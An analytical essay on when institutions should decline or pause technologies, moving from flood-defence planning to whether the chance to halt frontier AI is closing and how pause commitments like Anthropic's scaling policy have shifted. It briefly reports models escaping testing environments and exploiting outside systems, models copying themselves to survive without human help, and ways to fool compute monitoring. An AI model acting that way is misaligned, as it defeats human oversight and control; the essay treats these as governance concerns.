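In the original example the government should wait, though only just. It should act at once if the pollutant lasts longer, or if it could cancel the policy after ten years and recover at least about three-quarters of the money. The second case is a good argument for making early restrictions easy to lift. Scientists could end the DNA moratorium of 1974 with a show of hands, but Heidelberg could not recover what it had spent on its high-containment laboratory.

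Surprisingly, the case for waiting gets stronger in the last row, where the damage is more uncertain but its average is unchanged. If the damage turns out to be high, the government will adopt the policy either way. If there turns out to be none, a government that acted early will regret spending the money. Uncertainty about a danger is not by itself a reason to act sooner, though people often argue that it is. It may be one if a few more years of exposure could do irreparable harm.

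Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that economic irreversibility often has the larger effect, and counts political inflexibility as part of it. This fits the DNA rules, which stayed strict for more than a year after scientists set aside one of the main fears behind them.

However, waiting is valuable only if the choice will still be available later. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for intervening can weaken over time even as the evidence improves. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it.

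### Learning before use, or only through use

In the example so far, people learn the truth without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make the same assumption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which models technologies such as generative AI. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may reveal that the new technology is harmful, and some industries that have switched will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. The best policy in the model is to let the least dangerous industries adopt first and the others follow as confidence grows.

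In their numerical illustration, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After *t* quiet years, the chance that one is still to come is

0.2*e*^(−*t*/20) / (0.2*e*^(−*t*/20) + 0.8),

or about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. If a disaster strikes, half of the industries using the technology are stuck with it, and the damage is between one and five times an industry's output. On these figures, it should take about 40 years for every industry to adopt a technology that improves by 2.6% a year. For one that improves by 3.8% a year, it should take almost 60.

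Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage from a technology grows with its capabilities, so in their model a better technology should spread more slowly. But they find that faster improvement justifies faster adoption if the damage is small compared with the benefits. They also find that unregulated firms will adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a fixed date.

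The 40- and 60-year figures are rough illustrations and should not guide policy directly. The 20% comes from doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts on existential risk. The model also discounts the future at 4% a year, and adoption falls to zero as the technology's growth rate approaches that figure. The technology that takes almost 60 years grows at 3.8%, which is close to the limit.

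The assumption about learning matters even more. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls it "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only when people use the technology. Under learning by doing, an institution that waits in the two-period example would know no more in the second period than in the first. Adopting in the second period would be worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 100) = −12, so it would refuse and get nothing. Adopting at once is better than refusing as long as 18 − 0.2*K* is above zero, which means *K* is below 90.

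| Exit cost *K* | Adopt at once | Wait, if the truth comes out anyway | Refuse, if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **14** | 8 | 0 |
| 50 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 70 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

When the exit cost is between 50 and 90, the right decision depends entirely on how people learn. Gans reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. If users can easily give up a technology, learning by doing is a reason to adopt it faster. If they can never give it up, a planner inclined to adopt should hold back a little, while one inclined to refuse may want to adopt a little to learn.

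Fisher and Hanemann had discussed the same distinction almost forty years earlier and thought each case had to be settled by looking at the facts. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off California, but biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann thought that knowledge of environmental harm usually comes from research like the biologists'.

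They also asked how widely a technology must be used before anyone learns whether it is harmful. If a very small trial revealed everything, an institution could run the trial and hold back from wider use, and the threshold for *K* would return to 50. But Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology. Under that assumption, if a trial with a tenth of users found no harm, the probability of harm in the example would fall only from 20% to about 18%. It would have to fall below 9% before wider adoption made sense, which would take a trial with 60% of users.

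The historical cases are mixed. Chemists worked out the harm from CFCs after some forty years of use had raised no alarm, and the Surgeon General's committee learned very little from two years of leaded petrol sales. The swine flu vaccine supports Gans, because reports of a rare neurological disease came only after mass vaccination had begun. Gans's case is also strong for technologies whose effects depend on how people respond. A laboratory can't show how generative AI will change schools over ten years, or what a new social media algorithm will do to the people who use it.

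But wider use doesn't make it harder for each user to withdraw in either model. With leaded petrol it did, because motorists bought cars that needed it. Gans's argument for learning through use is strongest when use reveals harm faster than it creates dependence, so someone applying it would need to estimate both speeds.

### Plans with expiry dates

Flood planners have studied how long they can put off a decision. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for planning when nobody knows how quickly the sea will rise. Planners list possible measures and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. For example, a sea wall might be enough until the sea has risen by half a metre, which could happen in 2060 or in 2100.

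Planners usually draw the result like a metro map, with places where they can change from one measure to another. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) describes the finished plan as a set of actions to take now, options for later, and signals for when to use or reconsider those options.

The Potsdam climate institute's guide *Multiple-shot robust decision making (e.g. adaptation pathways)* states that the exact date when a measure expires does not matter, because the choice depends on having alternatives available. That is reasonable advice for choosing the first measure, but the date matters a great deal for deciding when to start on the next one, since a measure such as a large barrier takes many years to design and build.

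The guide's leading examples include London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012, and the Dutch Delta Programme. London's main defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that has closed against dangerous tides since 1982. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often, which leaves less time for maintenance. A government *Case study* of the tool that forecasts closures puts the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. Raising the walls upstream would delay reaching that limit, because the barrier could then stay open during higher tides.

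In the London case, an existing defence will stop being useful, which is different from losing a cheap chance to decline a technology. In both cases, planners have to begin before the expiry date, and the London plan also protects choices that could disappear. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* confirms that every option for replacing the barrier should stay open until the government chooses one, so somebody has to keep other building off the land those options would need.

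The Delta Programme protects the Netherlands, about a quarter of which lies below sea level. Under a law in force since 2012, the government reports to parliament on the programme every year, and a special commissioner oversees it. The commissioner reviews the main strategies every six years.

Rules for AI tend to be vaguer about what should prompt a change. Kolt and colleagues compared four prominent frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union, and found that all allow for revision but none specifies what information would prompt it. They do not see this as simply a defect, because very detailed rules cannot anticipate everything.

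### The latest useful signal

For any planned refusal, an institution can work out the last date on which a signal would still be useful:

latest useful signal = closing date − (time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out).

The time to detect a signal runs from its first appearance until the people responsible believe it. Suppose a chance to decline a technology closes at the start of 2030, and an institution needs 6 months to detect the signal, 12 to decide and 18 to carry out the decision. The signal then has to appear at least 36 months earlier, by the start of 2027.

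An institution that needed three years to act would have been too late in many of the historical cases. Officials had only about 14 months' notice of the first full hydrogen bomb test, for example. The institution would have had to become faster or find an earlier signal, because a more precise forecast of that test would not have helped.

Deciding is often the easiest step to shorten, because people can agree beforehand on what they will do. If such an agreement cut the 12 months to one, the signal could come as late as the start of December 2027.

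The closing date is usually uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be the start of 2028, 2030 or 2032. The average is 2030, but an institution that works back from the average will be too late one time in three. To be in time for all three dates, it would need the signal by the start of 2025.

Acting that early also has a cost. If the institution refuses by 2028 and the closing comes in 2032, it will have gone without the technology for four years in which it could still have withdrawn cheaply. Suppose each such year costs 1 and missing the closing costs *L*. The average costs are then

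- refusing by 2028: (0 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2
- refusing by 2030: (*L* + 0 + 2)/3
- refusing by 2032: (*L* + *L* + 0)/3.

If *L* is more than 4, missing the chance to decline would be worse than losing four years of benefits, so the institution loses the least by planning to refuse by 2028, the earliest date. If *L* is between 2 and 4, it should plan for 2030. Someone who expects a catastrophe will nearly always want to use the earliest plausible date, while someone who expects a moderate nuisance can reasonably take more risk.

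Detection can take far longer than six months when the signal is noisy. In 2022 Dutch researchers reported that sea-level rise in the southern North Sea had sped up from about 1.7 to 2.7 millimetres a year. The change happened in the early 1990s, but year-to-year variation hid it for almost three decades.

### Have the flood programmes kept to their triggers?

The Thames planners have monitored change well. The Environment Agency's *Aims and objectives* commits them to reviewing their indicators every five years and updating the plan at least every ten. A review in 2016 found that the sea had been rising by about 4.5 millimetres a year, slightly faster than the plan had projected. Another review in 2021 led to a revised plan in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), the plan's official web page, has carried a summary of the 15-year review since August 2026.

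They have also changed their deadlines in response to what they found. The table combines dates from the Environment Agency and *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), a paper on the revision.

| Task | Original deadline | Revised deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
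| Have the replacement in place | 2070 | 2070 |

The deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier moved 15 years earlier, even though the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had expected. Higher seas make the barrier close more often, and new projections of those closures suggested that the walls would need raising sooner. An institution that checked only whether the sea was rising faster than planned would have kept the old date.

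Past closures would have been a poor guide by themselves. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* counts 4 in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 74 in the 2010s. The totals appear to level off, but 50 of the 74 closures in the 2010s came in one stormy winter, 2013–14. Many closures were also made to leave room for rainwater coming down the river, not because of unusually high tides at sea. The oceanographer Ivan Haigh expected the barrier to reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if the closures for rainwater continued. If they stopped, forecasts improved and London raised its walls, he was fairly confident that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060.

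The replacement date may also have moved. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that London would need a new barrier 20 years earlier than planned. If that means 2050 instead of 2070, the choice of a replacement would be due by 2030 under the original plan, which allowed 20 years between choosing it and having it in place. The revised plan allowed 30 years, so the choice would have been due in 2020. Engineers could probably work faster than either schedule assumes, but the current 2040 deadline for choosing would leave them only ten years.

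The Dutch record is similar. In a 2018 study, Deltares, a Dutch water research institute, warned that sea-level rise could speed up sharply after 2050. The government started a research programme on the question the following year, and the main strategies stayed in place after the six-yearly review in 2020 while that work continued.

No indicator has yet reached a trigger that required either programme to start building something as large as a new storm barrier. The programmes have shown that public bodies can monitor slow changes for years and bring their own deadlines forward, which is more than most of the institutions in the historical cases managed. Meeting those deadlines will be harder. The chair of the review's advisory group noted in University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) that the Environment Agency is responsible for only 12% of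 the more than 3,000 defences along the estuary. IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* puts the cost of the whole plan at £16 billion, not all of which has been found.

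## Is the chance to decline frontier AI closing, and can anyone measure it?

London's flood planners know roughly how many times a year the Thames Barrier can close before it needs replacing. Nobody has a comparable limit for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. No government has decided to stop its development, and many people think none should. But a government that might want to stop it later has reason to ask how much harder stopping is becoming, and what it could count to track the change.

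### What stopping would take

Peter Barnett, who wrote *The Closing Window*, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organization that campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI work. The paper examines the narrower question of whether governments could still restrain AI if they came to believe it had become too dangerous.

Barnett starts with the controls that countries would need. Developers *train* a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it does well on large amounts of data. The controls would ban any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. To enforce the ban, countries would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research into training models with less computing. They would also let rivals check their compliance. People could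 keep using existing models.

The ban covers training because training a model is much easier to monitor than running one. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Anyone who has a model's weights can also copy them. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, so a developer who deleted a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival. Vannevar Bush similarly argued that outsiders could check an agreement on the hydrogen bomb only if it came before the first success.

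Barnett's broad definition of a dangerous model includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could greatly help someone build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make these controls more expensive or impossible, and grades how hard each would be to reverse.

| What governments need | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
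|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the chips | None | Existing chips scatter; chip production spreads | Owners learn to fool the monitoring |
| A training limit that works | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less computing | Developers train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | None |
| No dangerous model | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one operates without human help | None | None |
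| Political agreement | None | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |

The five developments in the "almost impossible" column all involve knowledge or software, which nobody can take back once others have it. Six more are difficult to reverse and four are reversible, but even a reversible one can do permanent damage. One of the fifteen is someone training a dangerous model, and Barnett judges that eight of the other fourteen could lead directly to it. Two of those eight, monitors being fooled and inspections being refused, are in the reversible column.

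The grades are Barnett's judgements, given without costs or dates, and some are debatable. Pierson's work on organised groups suggests that the political influence of AI companies will be harder to reverse than Barnett allows. Scattered chips may be easier to deal with than the paper suggests, because they wear out and go out of date within several years. If governments controlled new production, the missing chips would gradually matter less.

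Barnett thinks several of these developments are already under way. Smugglers and legitimate sellers are spreading chips to more countries, researchers are publishing ways to train across separate sites, and AI companies are racing to automate their own research. But nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. The paper concludes that there are "no reliable indicators before a point of no return". It therefore recommends cheap preparations now, such as tracking where chips are, keeping chip production concentrated, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and holding talks between the United States and China.

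The argument doesn't fully support this conclusion. In Arthur's model of two competing technologies, someone who didn't know where lock-in would happen could still see whether one technology's lead was growing. Barnett makes a good case that nobody can locate the point of no return for AI, but governments might still be able to measure how fast they are approaching it. How well they can do so varies a great deal between the fifteen developments.

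### Chips and spending

Chip production is the easiest to watch. A few plants make nearly all high-end AI chips, and their most important inputs, including advanced memory and lithography machines, also come from a few suppliers. New manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. A rival supply chain would therefore have most of the features Collingridge looked for, and foreign governments would probably notice it years before it produced many chips.

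Chips already sold are harder to track. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but knowing where most of it is can be falsely reassuring. If this computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and 5% of it always escaped tracking, the untracked amount would also grow 2.5-fold a year.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note from the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. Contracts for future years are a better sign than past bills of whether the chance to decline is closing, because they have dates and someone would have to pay to break them.

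How much of this money owners would lose depends on what a government declined. Barnett's controls would let data centres go on running existing models, so owners would lose only the extra income they expected from better ones. Giving up AI altogether would cost them far more. An analyst could estimate each loss as Erickson did for power stations, by working out what compensation owners would need, but could not get either figure from total spending alone.

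### How much computing does a frontier model need?

Lawmakers have used the amount of computation in training to decide which AI models their rules cover. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

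Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms and argued that training compute was no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

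The statement surprised people who follow the subject. Four days earlier, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, had been arguing about where to set a federal threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations. That may be right for the very largest models, but it is at least ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models.

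SB 53 applies to any company that has trained even one model above the law's threshold. But it requires a public report only when a developer releases a new frontier model, so many important releases may not need one. A company that kept all its models below the threshold would not be covered, however capable those models were.

Legislators could lower the threshold, but they would have to keep lowering it. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After one year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to drop to between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.7 × 10²⁴ to cover the same capability. Each cut would apply the rules to more small developers, and Sacks objected to a 10²⁵ threshold because the cost of complying could give richer laboratories an advantage.

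The consequences for a treaty could be more serious. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous user backslashN called Kaplan's figure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing. Such agreements assume that anyone training a dangerous model needs a cluster too big to hide. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that a developer using newer methods could match it with 10²⁶.

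A rough calculation gives the size of such a project. An H100, a widely used AI chip, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. They would need around 40 megawatts of power, which is hard to conceal from a determined government. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only 290 chips, which could fit in an ordinary building.

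Suppose inspectors could find any cluster of 29,000 chips but none of 290. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would be trainable in secret once progress had closed that hundredfold gap. The time this takes is

years = ln 100 / ln(yearly fall in computing needed × yearly growth of hidden clusters).

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Hidden clusters stay the same size | Hidden clusters grow 2.5-fold a year |
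|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |

If algorithms improve slowly, preventing the growth of hidden clusters gains almost two years. If they improve at the highest estimated rate, it gains about ten weeks. This is why Barnett's controls include limits on research as well as on chips, although research is far harder to inspect.

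The table also shows that only part of the problem is measurable. Intelligence agencies can estimate the size of hidden clusters, and companies know how fast their algorithms are improving. But the calculation starts from the number of operations the first dangerous model will take, and nobody knows whether that is 10²⁶, 10²⁸, or fewer than people have already used.

### What outsiders can see of AI progress

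In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published another possible measure, *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

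Nobody is sure what this means, because other measures of capability have not sped up nearly as much. Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where developers reward it for doing tasks well. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

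A measure also becomes less trustworthy once a rule depends on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support using loss as one limit among several but warn that developers could game it. For instance, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would make it look poor at predicting ordinary text.

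Tests of what finished models can do avoid this problem but have others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing measure has equal steps. Ten more points on a test may be a small improvement at one level and a huge one at another, so a steeper line on a chart need not mean that AI is improving faster. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) warns that models are reaching the top of the tests that developers once used to show what their models could not do. A government would need such tests if it hoped to act just before models became dangerous.

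Outsiders also see the results late. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report on Kaplan's charts, identifies three unreleased models in them, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. By Barnett's account, the irreversible step is training a dangerous model, which may happen months before outsiders can test it.

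### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI systems could do most AI research, restrictions on human researchers would achieve little. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated early in the year that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of January. Later evidence is better but mostly secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR and Anthropic's own researchers had that evidence and were still very uncertain how to interpret it.

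Progress is hard to measure partly because the same improvement can look large or small depending on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves 10% in a tiny training run and makes a large one four times as efficient. Davidson wants companies to publish enough data for others to judge. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes a start with three measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. If several companies reported these regularly, in the same way and with outside checks, the reports could give more warning than any public test. At present a company chooses what to disclose about itself, much as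 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation did.

### Dependence and politics

Counting the jobs, skills and older systems that organisations have given up would reveal more about dependence on AI than counting users. Even an accurate user count would reveal little about how hard it would be to stop, because it would treat someone who asks a chatbot for recipes, and could give it up tomorrow, the same as a hospital that has dismissed its medical typists. The existing counts are also disputed, and a Radar Digital headline in December 2026 reported questions about OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users.

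The gap between the leading models and the best *open-weight* ones, which anybody can download, is easier to interpret. The open-weight models are currently months behind. If the gap stays that short, a government would have only months to act after a company builds its first dangerous model before a similar open-weight one is released, which nobody can recall.

AI companies have also organised politically. Leading the Future, a campaign fund started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from investors and technology executives, backs candidates who favour light regulation. Barnett expects this influence to grow, and mentions a company that apparently paid for an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. But the industry is not united. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked Congress for a safety law, and Sacks was responding to him.

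Public opinion may be making AI easier to refuse. In November 2026 American voters opposed data centres in local ballots. These votes are weak evidence about frontier AI itself, because a town that turns away a data centre does not stop anyone from training a model elsewhere. They suggest, though, that heavy use of AI has not yet made its infrastructure popular.

California went further on 18 November, when *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. It cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The legislature has not yet acted on the recommendations, and a shutdown order would do little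 against a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. But California, which once asked companies mainly for information, is now seeking the power to stop them, so the ability to refuse is not declining everywhere.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, describes the problem facing lawmakers as an "evidence dilemma". In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) explains that because AI changes so fast, lawmakers who respond too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm.

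This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but it usefully adds that a regulation can also become hard to change. A reasonable rule can go out of date quickly, as the computing thresholds did, or last long after its main justification has gone, as the DNA guidelines did.

*Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, since the law makes companies produce evidence about risks that can inform later rules. This is sensible, but nearly all of that evidence concerns harm. An incident report covers what a model did, but not how many chips have gone missing or how much less computing the next developer will need. A legislature could gather excellent evidence that AI was dangerous but lose the means of stopping it in the meantime. Barnett's proposed reporting rules would partly fill this gap, because they cover stocks of chips as well as incidents.

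### Closing, already closed, or many separate choices?

Barnett's view that the chance is closing fits most of the measurements. Hidden computing power is probably growing, the computing needed is falling, and each year more money depends on continued progress. The view's weakness is that it lacks a date. In 2023 someone could have given the same advice to act early, and someone could give it again in 2030, with no observation that would clearly prove it wrong. The missing date matters less for the preparations Barnett recommends than it would for a ban, because tracking chips costs little and would be useful whether the chance closed in two years or in ten.

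Others suspect that the chance has already gone. backslashN asked whether the day when unmonitored computing becomes dangerous was "maybe already here". Powerful models are free to download, many useful algorithms are public, and rival governments all want the technology. This view is correct for models whose weights are already public, since nobody can withdraw them, but it is much weaker for models that nobody has trained yet. If Nesov's guess is roughly right, matching Fable 5.0 still takes tens of thousands of H100s or a smaller number of newer chips, and governments could find most sites of that size if they agreed to look. They may not agree, but the lack of an agreement in 2026 does not rule out a later one. Refrigeration seemed to depend permanently on CFCs only a few years before the Montreal Protocol restricted them.

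There may also be no single chance to decline AI. Some computer scientists, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly through one sector after another, as electricity did. A court can decline software that recommends sentences, and an army can decline weapons that choose their own targets, whatever anyone else does with AI. Each choice has its own contract, suppliers and exit cost, so officials can often use the usual methods to tell when the chance to decline is closing. The history of CFCs supports judging each use separately, because CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans years before they were easy to replace in refrigerators.

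Deciding on AI one use at a time works well when the harm comes from the use being decided on. A court that refuses sentencing software protects its own defendants, but it does nothing about a model that could help a stranger make a biological weapon or could build a more dangerous successor inside a company's data centre. The decision that matters for those risks is whether to train the model, and the people who buy AI for courts, hospitals and schools have no part in it.

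## What does this imply for timing pauses and conditional commitments on AI?

A few companies decide whether to train the most capable AI models, and some have promised to hold back in certain circumstances. A *conditional commitment* is a promise to pause, restrict or add safeguards once a measurable condition, the *trigger*, is met. Such a promise can save the months people would otherwise spend deciding what to do. But somebody still has to check whether the trigger has been met, take the promised action, catch anyone who cheats, and know when to resume.

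### How a commitment works and where it can fail

Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme with all of these parts in *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023). Each developer would test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to make biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, hold back similar models and publish no related research. The developer or an auditor would tell the other companies, which would take the same steps. They would all investigate, add safeguards and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between companies, a shared auditor or a law.

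Alaga and Schuett did not define what would trigger a pause. They wanted a very high threshold, because pausing is so intrusive, but one low enough to catch every dangerous model, and they called the balance an open question. They did not define a "similar" model either, so a rival could avoid pausing by arguing that its model was different. They cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That statement is easy to agree with because each person can interpret "sufficiently" differently.

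Measurement can fail because a test finds an ability only if the testers know how to bring it out. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett knew of no dedicated tests for some of the abilities that worried them most. The promised pause can also be impossible, because nobody can pause a model that people have already downloaded. The scheme would therefore bar its members from releasing frontier model weights. Companies would lose less by pausing if they had planned other work for their chips and avoided promising release dates.

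Nobody would enforce the scheme by default. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers, or giving an outside body the right to read documents and interview staff. They also warn that rivals who agree among themselves to hold back products may break competition law, which is one reason to let an auditor or a regulator pass on the news. The DNA moratorium, with its fixed meeting, and the open-ended rules that followed it showed that the condition for resuming matters too.

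### What happened to Anthropic's triggers

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month as the coordinated-pausing proposal. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed Anthropic to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic designed the early tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It measured progress in effective computing, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The tests were supposed to leave a sixfold margin, and the company would test again whenever effective computing had grown fourfold, so a model more than a factor of six away from a threshold at one test would still be short of it at the next.

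According to the policy's version history (Anthropic 2026), Anthropic's techniques could not predict the distance to a threshold with any confidence, and in October 2024 it dropped the requirement for a sixfold margin. It also extended the longest gap between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work, after finishing one round three days late. It turned the threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it. That May, eight days before first putting its next security standard into effect, it expanded the kinds of insider that the standard did not have to stop.

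Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some were good. It also added thresholds, including one for models that speed up AI research. But it was rewriting the thresholds it had to follow as its models got closer to reaching them.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list alone. It argues that if one developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace. An executive had told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI had added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025, which allowed it to adjust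 its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of the AI companies, is less forgiving. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credits the old policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks and with inspiring parts of the laws in California and New York. But he thinks Anthropic changed requirements when they became inconvenient and has now basically given up on hard commitments.

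The February policy retains two promises to delay. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every frontier competitor has contained its risks and Anthropic has not. Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and it is also where a pause by everyone would be most useful.

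*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American securities regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met one of the triggers, the threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. This was "based on what we expect from future models", not on what the company had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model did not cross the threshold, though it was unsure. The company relied on a forecast for this decision even though it had dropped its sixfold margin two years earlier because it could not forecast well enough.

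Under the February policy, reaching this threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, thorough logging of its own AI development, and a risk report with outside review, but not to stopping. In April the company added a reminder that it could pause whenever it thought fit.

### The case for pausing early

People who want a pause now expect Barnett's obstacles to keep growing, with more developers to restrain, more income at stake and more sites to check. *The Closing Window* suggests that states that do not trust any monitoring device could, as a last resort, disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the power is off. That would mean giving up existing AI services as well as new ones, so it becomes harder every year as hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on them.

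Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland expects that learning to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks no purely American pause could be long enough.

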